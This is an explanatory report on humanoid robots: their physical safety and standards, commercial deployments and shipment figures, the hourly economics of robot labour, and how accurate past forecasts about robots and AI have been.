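Few humanoids have worked long enough to be placed in the table. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to the Claims Journal article, which gives no count of failures. The hypothetical fleet would work that many hours in just over three days.

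### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

A factory robot arm is bolted to the floor, and in an emergency a safety system can cut power to its motors while brakes hold the arm in place. A humanoid that has to balance will fall over if it loses power.

The robot also falls quickly. If we treat it as a weight on top of a one-metre stick, a lean of one degree grows to 20 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A 65-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres releases about 510 joules, roughly the energy of a 13-kilogram suitcase falling four metres.

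Digit therefore has an emergency stop, known as a category 1 stop, that keeps its actuators powered until it can stop without falling, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This depends on the motors, battery and balancing software still working, but a fault in one of them may be why somebody pressed the button.

Earlier versions of the Digit robot had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 detects people and can move out of their way, stand still or sit down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Sitting is useful because a low, stable robot has much less distance to fall if it loses power.

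Agility has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. But a robot that stops when people come near loses working time, and 20 stops an hour of 30 seconds each would take up a sixth of it.

### What the safety standards cover

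Many safety rules for robots come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its main standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, covers the robot and its installation. The 2025 edition added earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact, according to the website Humanoid Liability. But ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

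The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap.

| Standard | What it covers | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft, June 2026 |

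The new ISO standard is for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it excludes homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A humanoid that works alone and calls an operator only when stuck seems to be included. A second part, on how to install these robots safely for a particular job, will follow.

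Novanta, a company with staff in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development of the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to publication in mid-2028, though Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without cages by April 2028, which could be before the standard is ready. Companies can often deploy a machine before a standard for it exists, but they then have to convince every customer and insurer themselves that it is safe.

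China has moved faster with a different kind of standard. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half a strolling pace. They also require a robot to succeed at least 90% of the time when grasping rigid objects with one arm, and 85% with soft or fragile ones, which still allows about one failure in seven. An expert who helped draft them called these figures a minimum standard.

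The speed limit does more to prevent injuries from collisions than from the robot falling over. A 65-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres a second has about eight joules of kinetic energy, roughly a sixtieth of what it releases when it topples.

### Proving that a learned policy is safe

Engineers can analyze a conventional safety device, such as a light beam that stops a machine when somebody walks through it, by listing the ways it could fail and testing each one. A learned policy may have billions of parameters, and nobody can list all the situations in which it will make the robot move dangerously.

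As with self-driving cars, testing alone would take a very long time. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the earlier shortcut, the maker would need three million hours without such a failure. The 1,000-robot fleet could run for that many hours in 150 days, but only if people were already working beside the robots and the maker didn't change the software. Agility's 65,000 hours are about 2% of the three million.

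Makers can add a separate system that overrides the policy, so that they don't have to prove the whole policy is safe. This system can be much simpler than a policy that sorts parts, because it only has to slow or stop the robot when somebody comes too close. Waymo's cars have a similar check on their planned paths.

A robot still has to recognise people, and Digit 5 uses AI for that. If the system detected people in 99.9% of encounters and each robot had 200 encounters a day, each robot would miss somebody about once every five days. Most of these misses would be harmless, because the policy would usually steer around the person anyway and the cameras would have many more chances to detect them. But if the system missed someone because they were crouching behind a trolley, checking again from the same place might not help.

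Speed and distance checks also don't prevent some of the harm a household robot could do. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids in a care home and illustrate the essay with a request to run a bath "nice and toasty". A robot could fill that bath with scalding water while moving slowly and keeping well away from everyone. To rule this out, the maker has to show that the policy accounts for the danger of hot water to frail skin, which is much harder than showing that the robot stops when someone is a metre away.

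The new ISO standard is intended to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, according to Novanta. This is sensible while the technology is changing quickly, but it leaves open what evidence would be enough to show that a learned policy is safe. Research offers limited help so far. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, with fewer on standards or on software robustness and cybersecurity.

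### Can simpler robots avoid these problems?

A robot doesn't need legs or fingers to be useful. A robot on a wide wheeled base can lose power without falling over, and it can carry a bigger battery and stronger motors. ISO has been preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance. Newman agrees that wheels make several of his problems easier, but notes that most wheeled robots can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle themselves to reach into a cupboard. Those limits may matter little in a factory or a single-storey flat.

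There are reasons to use simpler grippers besides the difficulty of building hands. Physical Intelligence's robots did almost all of Holson's chores with them, and Generalist's best results also came from two-fingered robots. Those robots often failed, but finer hands would not have fixed every failure, because many came from the software. Digit 5 can switch between a paddle, a pincer, a claw and a five-fingered hand, so a customer who only moves bins doesn't have to maintain 25 joints.

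Simple grippers do less well when a job requires moving an object within the hand or working by feel. A plumber who reaches behind a basin to start a nut on its thread does both. Robot makers can sometimes change the job, for example by giving the robot a special tool or redesigning the nut, but they can't do this for every old bathroom.

Barriers let companies use robots near people before the robots are safe enough to share a space with them, and this works well where a job stays in one place. Barriers are of little use in a home, because the person who wants help is usually in the same room as the robot.

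Chinese manufacturers have cut prices sharply. McKinsey put the cost of most prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000, while Unitree sells humanoids for less than $10,000. A low price makes wear easier to tolerate, because an owner can keep a spare robot or replace a worn one instead of repairing it. Small, light robots also do less damage when they fall. But McKinsey says Unitree's humanoids have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing, which makes them better suited to research and demonstrations than to industrial work. Several of these robots can't replace one strong robot in a warehouse that needs to move 20-kilogram boxes, however cheap they become.

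## What work are robots doing now, and does it pay?

Most robots at work today are older kinds that each do one narrow job. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024, many of them arms that weld, lift or paint. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and households have bought tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

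These robots are profitable because their owners have arranged the surroundings to suit them, or because the job needs little handling. Epoch AI reviewed how robots perform on specific tasks and found that robots that mainly move from place to place are already used commercially to deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. For most jobs that involve handling or assembling objects, robots are still largely confined to the laboratory. Makers of general-purpose robots want their machines to take over those jobs, and they are selling more humanoids than any other type.

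### Who is buying humanoids?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids manufacturers have shipped. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026, two from market research firms and one from a Chinese industry alliance. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a count from another research firm, IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest count, which comes from a second Chinese industry body, the Committee of 100.

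| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese makers |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China |

Both Chinese bodies count more robots from China than the research firms count in the whole world. The bodies and the firms may define "humanoid" differently, since some robots have wheels and others are the size of a child. But shipments clearly grew, roughly quadrupling in a year by Counterpoint's count and more than quintupling by IDC's. Counterpoint later put shipments at over 16,000 for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 for the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Another quarter like that would bring the year's total to about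 54,000.

The robots' uses are harder to establish. The Next Web reported that most buyers were still research institutions, but Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, estimates that factories account for about 50% of Chinese demand, government and private programmes for 30%, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Counterpoint found that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter.

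These accounts conflict less if many of the robots that factories buy are not yet doing factory work. The Committee of 100 says the industry has moved from small trials to routine deployment, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes manufacturers putting robots on trial factory lines. A robot on a trial line counts as a factory sale whether or not it does useful work.

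Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were in place worldwide in 2025, but that only the low thousands were working. He thinks buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Zhou sells parts to this industry, so he has little reason to make it look small. If "low thousands" means 10% to 20% of the total, and the same share of this year's 38,000 humanoids do real work, about 4,000 to 8,000 of them will be working. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

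### Digit in the warehouse

Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record of any humanoid robot. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a commercial contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). By November 2025, Digit had moved 100,000 totes there with about 98% accuracy.

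That total averages about 196 totes a day for the whole site, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Agility's accounts. A practised worker moves dozens an hour, so one person could probably have done each day's work in a single shift. The average includes weekends and the slow early months, and the robots may often have been waiting for totes, so Digit could be much faster when busy. Outsiders can't check, because neither company has published totes per hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. If 98% accuracy means that two totes in 100 went wrong, staff had about four problems a day to fix.

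Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. GXO still agreed in October 2026 to put Digit in two more warehouses from early 2027, and it is testing humanoids from two other makers. 钛媒体 interprets this as paying to learn. That seems right, because a handful of robots is a small expense for a large logistics company, and GXO will know how to use them if they improve.

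Agility went public in November 2026, so it has had to disclose more than its rivals. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362. It leases its Digit robot for about $8,500 a month, so that revenue is about what three or four robots would bring in over six months at full price. Agility had nine committed customer sites by October, but the number of robots at each is small. Its slides list three at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, a car-parts supplier, though Schaeffler says it has three. secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026) adds that three more manufacturers are in paid programmes.

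All the Digit robots together have worked 65,000 hours, which two and a half robots could have logged by running day and night for nearly three years.

The company also has a conditional order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 of its new Digit 5 robots, from a single customer that Agility classes as a related party. According to 钛媒体, each task that Digit 5 learns to do at an agreed speed releases another batch of robots. This is a sensible contract for an unproven machine, since the customer pays only for abilities the robot turns out to have. But the order is therefore weak evidence that the robot already has those abilities, and Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s.

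Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and tested its humanoid robot, Digit, several times, but by June 2026 Amazon was no longer an active commercial customer. Agility says it completed the pilots and hopes to resume with Digit 5. Amazon has already redesigned its warehouses around specialised machines, which may leave little for a humanoid to do. If so, humanoids will have their best chance in buildings that nobody has automated yet.

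### Factories, shops and homes

Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture during an 11-month trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, which works out to about 72 parts an hour. A full cycle of three parts took 84 seconds, which would allow nearly 130 an hour, so the robots apparently spent much of their running time waiting or stopped. Figure aimed for no interventions per shift but did not publish how often its robots achieved this. It said the forearm failed more than any other robot part.

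The best result from a short trial comes from China. PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to Nexithon Technologies. This supports a failure rate below about 0.13%, or reliability close to 99.9%, but the trial was too short to show how long the robot's hands last. The G2 also cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and have an estimated payback time of 18 months. Both robots handle a small range of objects at a fixed station, where learned control faces the least variety.

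Other long runs are harder to interpret. In November 2026 AGIBOT, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, ran six robots for 24 hours in a Shanghai shop, and four of them finished. If the other two stopped because of faults, there was one failure for every 48 to 72 robot-hours, depending on when they stopped. At that rate, a shop with six robots would need to repair or rescue one about every ten hours. Xiaomi has run its humanoid for an eight-hour factory shift but withheld the number of parts it handled, so a buyer can't tell whether it kept up with the line.

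In 2025, Boston Dynamics, which is owned by the carmaker Hyundai, tested its Atlas humanoid by having it sort roof racks at Hyundai's plant in Georgia. The two companies announced in January 2026 that Atlas would begin regular work there in 2028, putting parts in order for the assembly line, and would move on to assembling components by 2030. Even though Hyundai owns both the robot maker and the factory, it has allowed two years before Atlas starts the simpler job.

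Robots for the home are further behind. The robotics company 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Owners can let a remote operator take over chores that the robot can't do alone. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch, an operator in a headset controlled everything she saw it do, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X expected the robot to do more of the work on its own as the company collected data from homes. At the launch 1X gave no figure for how much of the work operators would do, so buyers couldn't tell how much human labour they were paying for.

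### What an hour of robot work costs

Published estimates of a humanoid robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, shows that these estimates measure different things. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers electricity, software and maintenance but leaves out the cost of the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. The highest figures come from early deployments, where robots stood idle for much of the time and people had to watch them.

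The hourly cost of Agility's robot, Digit, depends heavily on how many hours it works. A year's lease and a share of the set-up fee come to about $107,000. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that this works out to $17 an hour if the robot works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, but $51 if it works a 40-hour week. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, so the robot is cheaper only if it works about 68 hours a week or more.

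Even this assumes that Digit does as much work in an hour as a person. JPMorgan estimates that two humanoids currently do the work of one person. At that rate the $17 becomes $34, and the robot costs more than the person even when it works 120 hours a week.

A general formula makes it easier to see what matters. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is

(*P* / (*L* × *H*) + *R* / *H* + *S*) / *v*

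where *P* is the price of the robot with installation, *L* its life in years, *H* the hours it works per year, *R* the yearly cost of repairs and software, *S* the cost of human help per hour, and *v* its output as a share of a person's. (Work that has to be redone lowers *v*.)

A hypothetical robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts on weekdays. Repairs and software cost $15,000 a year. A person paid $30 an hour spends six minutes of every hour helping the robot, which gets half as much done per hour as a worker. Each hour of robot time costs $5 for hardware, $3.75 for repairs and software, and $3 for help, for a total of $11.75. Because the robot is half as productive, it costs $23.50 to do what a worker does in an hour, less than Agility's figure of $30.50 for a worker. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

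| Input | Starting value | Cost if it is twice as bad | Cost if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output relative to a person | 50% | $47.00 | $11.75 |
| Hours worked per year | 4,000 | $41.00 | $14.75 |
| Price | $100,000 | $33.50 | $18.50 |
| Life | 5 years | $33.50 | $18.50 |
| Repairs and software | $15,000 a year | $31.00 | $19.75 |
| Human help | 6 minutes an hour | $29.50 | $20.50 |

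Output matters most because every cost is divided by it. Even if this robot were free, the work would cost $13.50, more than it costs with a $100,000 robot that matches a person's output. Price gets most of the attention, perhaps because it is the only number makers publish.

Running a robot for more hours each year may save less than the table shows. If the robot wears out after a fixed 20,000 hours of work, doubling its hours per year halves its life in years, and the cost falls only to $19.75. This is one reason short-lived hands are a serious problem.

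Human help appears to affect the cost least because the example starts with so little of it. If a person paid $30 an hour controlled the robot full-time, the cost would rise to $77.50. That would be too much to pay for moving totes, unless the recordings were valuable as training data or the operators earned much less.

Slowness matters much less in a home than in a warehouse. A household that pays $499 a month and uses its robot for an hour a day pays about $16 an hour. If the robot takes four times as long as a person, it can work for four hours while everyone is out and finish the same chores for the same fee. The need for human help matters more, because the whole fee would cover only about 33 minutes a day of an operator's time at $30 an hour, with nothing left to pay for the robot.

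### Able to do the work, but rarely cheaper

These examples cover a few jobs, while Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) tries to cover the whole US economy. Its main findings are that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks.

The study defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. This includes automated car washes but excludes surgical systems under a doctor's full control, InternetUA reports. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the researchers reviewed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, weighting them by the time workers spend on each task and the number of people in each job. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time. Robots can do 74% of that physical work, or 34% of all work by time.

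The meaning of "can perform" explains a good deal of the gap. The researchers rated tasks by where a robot can do them, and distinguished three kinds of place:

- places designed around robots, such as an assembly line
- fairly orderly places, such as a warehouse
- unpredictable places, such as a public road

A task counts towards the 74% even if robots can do it only on an assembly line, and most of the tasks are possible only in limited settings. The figure also combines the abilities of many different machines, so no single robot comes near it. The ability it measures is therefore much closer to dependable work at one prepared site than to mastering robotics, which requires working in unfamiliar places. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low because today's robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled conditions.

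Robots are cheaper than people for fewer than one in 100 of the tasks they can do. Packing is one of the few occupations where robots compete on cost, and they can do 97% of its tasks. 최 contrasts this with welding. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. A person switches between these tasks at no extra cost, but an employer using specialised robots may need several machines, each idle for most of the day. A general-purpose robot could avoid this problem if it were fast enough at each task.

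Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, Anthropic estimates that it will take 40 years for robots to become cost-competitive in 10% of job tasks. The study's figures therefore imply that robots must become roughly 70% cheaper (1 − 0.97^40) to reach that share. A 20% price cut would raise it only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

How soon that happens depends heavily on the assumed rate. These figures hold wages and everything else constant.

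| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until robots are 70% cheaper |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | between 5 and 6 |
| 30% | between 3 and 4 |

Some recent prices have fallen far faster than 3%. Unitree's H1 humanoid cost about $90,000 in 2023, its G1 cost $16,000 in 2024 and its R1 cost $5,900 in 2025, a drop of 93% in two years. But each model is smaller than the one before, and none of them can do a warehouse worker's job. A fair comparison would track robots that do the same work, and the best evidence for now suggests that their costs are rising. 钛媒体 reports that the parts for a Digit 4 cost about $125,000, while those for a Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 at launch because it carries more sensors and safety computers.

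Over five years, Agility expects to spend $240,000 on each robot: $150,000 on parts, $15,000 on installation and $75,000 on software and maintenance. It expects the parts to cost $75,000 once it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year, a fall of 80%, but it hasn't said when it will reach those volumes. If the parts fell to $30,000 and nothing else changed, the total would halve to $120,000. To make the robot 70% cheaper, Agility would also have to spend much less on looking after it, so reliability affects the price as well.

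Forty years is probably too long, though, because robots can become competitive in ways other than a lower price. In the worked example, a 90% price cut saves $9 an hour, while raising the robot's output to a person's level saves $11.75. A software update could in principle provide some of that extra output to robots that customers already have. Practice has also made robots faster at handling objects in the laboratory, where Physical Intelligence's robots doubled the number of espressos they made per hour.

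However, the study found that robots have gained capabilities slowly, each year becoming able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, it would take 34 years before they could do half of the 26% of physical work they still can't do. That average comes from 50 years in which engineers programmed most robots by hand, so it may not predict well how fast robots that learn will improve. Anthropic also warns that regulation and people's preferences can keep robots out of jobs they could do cheaply. For example, a hospital may still want a person to help patients out of bed even when a robot can do it for less.

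## How accurate have past forecasts about robots and AI been?

Anthropic's 40-year estimate extends a slow past trend, while Tesla expects to sell humanoids to other companies in about a year. Earlier forecasts help us judge how far to trust either kind of date. Most forecasters have expected capable robots too soon. But several careful people expected AI to master games and mathematics much later than it did, so adding ten years to every date would be a mistake.

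### Simon and Minsky

In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". It took almost 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. This forecast was 29 to 59 years too early, depending on what counts as important.

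Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so it was one of the first forecasts to give a date, 1985, for mastering robotics.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. Even on a generous view of today's AI, that took two generations. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

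These men had seen real demonstrations. Newell and Simon's own program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a famous logic textbook, and they had some reason to think chess would follow. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected a significant advance from about ten people working for one summer. (It is one of five cases that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.)

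### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Famous quotations are a poor sample of past forecasts, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 estimated when AI would be as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each estimate to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass the forecaster during their career. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan the researchers could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death, so the data didn't support another theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

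The best-known finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they mistook a column recording how people justified their forecasts for one recording who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

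Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working on human-level AI, 54% of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. These groups are small, but the people working on human-level AI seem to have expected it soonest. MIRI, a research institute where Sotala worked, notes that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions, so the database probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

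Armstrong and Sotala expected AI forecasts to be poor, because experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no feedback for 20 years. By this reasoning, a forecast of next year's success rate on a shared robot test deserves more trust than a predicted date for mastering robotics.

### How far has the Optimus date moved?

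Elon Musk's dates for selling Optimus to other companies allow a more exact calculation. The first two dates come from Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Pushes Back Timeline for Optimus Robots*, the third from Lambert, and the last from Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | When he expected it | Longest wait implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies | by 2025 | 20 months |
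| July 2024 | High production for other companies | 2026 | 29 months |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies | around the end of 2027 | 14 months |
| December 2026 | A useful robot, made at scale | around the last quarter of 2027 | 13 months |

If the April 2024 date meant the end of 2025, Tesla's target for first deliveries slipped 24 months in the 30 months to October 2026, or 0.8 years per year. If it meant the middle of 2025, the target slipped a full year per year and was as far away in October 2026 as in April 2024. The target for high production slipped less, by about 12 months in 28, or 0.4 years per year.

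When a date slips at a steady rate *s*, a promised wait of *W* months turns into

*W* / (1 − *s*)

If the delivery date slips by 0.8 months for every month that passes, the 14 months that Musk promised in October become 70, and the first deliveries come in August 2032. If it slips by 0.4 months, they become about 23, and the deliveries come in September 2028. These estimates are crude, because four dates can't show that the slipping will continue, and Tesla has started early production since the first two. Musk also said the latest date depends on better hands, AI and durability.

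Elon Musk has predicted demonstrations more accurately than products. In August 2021 he expected a prototype of Tesla's humanoid robot the following year, and Tesla showed one in September 2022. At that event he thought customers could order the robot in three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027. This now looks like a better guess than the ones he made in 2024, even though Tesla knew much more about the robot by then.

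Another of Musk's forecasts will be easy to check. On October 21, 2026, he promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance.

### Brooks's scorecard

Unlike most sceptics, Rodney Brooks gives dates that anyone can check. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most are in the form "no earlier than" a given year, some are "by" a given year, and a few are "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

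The table lists Brooks's main predictions about robots and AI, with the scores he gave them in January 2026 and in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's score |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right (language models, 2023) |
| Laboratory demo of a robot getting around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | no earlier than 2026 | Right so far; no demo yet |
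| A robot that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door, in use | no earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | no earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is right if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2090 or never. Such predictions can only fail by being too pessimistic, so a forecaster could avoid errors by choosing very late dates. Of Brooks's six predictions about robots, only the one about hands also has a latest date, to which he added "I hope!". His record is therefore good evidence that faster forecasts were wrong, but much weaker evidence that his own dates are about right.

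Brooks predicted, for example, that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so he marked the prediction correct, though he called the date "probably wildly optimistic". His predictions that something will happen "by" a certain date can fail by expecting it too soon, and some have. He expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused flights.

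He has also been too pessimistic about how fast complex hardware can spread. By his own account, San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like" his driverless taxi eight years earlier than he predicted. He also didn't foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It had flown 46 times by 2018 and 582 times by 2026.

Brooks scored the two 2028 robot predictions about 18 months early because he had seen no real progress towards either in more than eight years. He is probably right, since someone would have to go from no convincing demonstration to a working product by the end of 2027, but an outside referee would have waited. He was also early in scoring his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, reasoning that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in a year. Waymo reached 15 in 2026, but adding another 35 in time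 still seems very unlikely.

The main criticism is that Brooks judges his own predictions and adjusts the definitions. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter accused him of "rules lawyering". Brooks had ruled out small four-legged robots as home robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful, though his 2018 prediction mentioned neither condition. Another commenter replied that those robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it. That is a fair defence of the verdict, but Brooks gave different reasons. His 2023 hit is also generous, since language models are a form of deep learning.

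He has also changed a definition to his own disadvantage by counting taxis with remote helpers, which made his 50-city prediction easier to beat.

In another Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter suggested that Brooks put his predictions on a public forecasting site such as Metaculus, where other people would judge the outcomes instead of Brooks himself. The record would be even more useful if he also gave probabilities.

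### Four time scales

Brooks thinks many bad forecasts come from confusing processes that run at different speeds. In *Four Time Scales*, Brooks distinguishes these:

1. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. The first mathematical models of neurons date from 1943, and deep learning took over image recognition in 2012.
2. Hype can spread in about a year. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and by August 2026 nearly every AI advertisement on them was about agents.
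3. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
4. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

If these stages follow one another, a new idea needs at least 80 years to change the economy. Brooks's distinction is sound, and it matches the gap between a robot's first success on camera and its widespread use. The numbers are less certain, because coding agents went from Devin's disputed video to writing much of the leading laboratories' code in under three years, though only in one industry that was unusually eager to adopt them.

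The time scales also can't be used to predict a date until people agree on a starting year. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) appeared around 2023, which would put solid demonstrations between 2033 and 2043. But if the count starts in 1992, when Brooks began building humanoids, the demonstrations were due by 2012.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs and knew as much about computer Go as almost anyone, guessed it would take another ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and less than two years after Coulom's.

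Forecasts about mathematics have also underestimated progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's score on a set of competition problems called MATH. The best model at the time got about 7% right. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, but a model reached 50% in June 2022.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano lost his bets on self-driving cars by being too optimistic about a physical task, but he was too cautious about an intellectual one, mathematics. He gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold level, though one surprise doesn't prove that 8% was a bad estimate.

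Armstrong and Sotala offer a way to think about such surprises. They distinguish progress through grind, meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind tolerably well. Release dates for video games, for instance, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In 2012 they thought its age suggested that a solution was probably not close. It lasted another 14 years. (P versus NP, their other example, is still open.)

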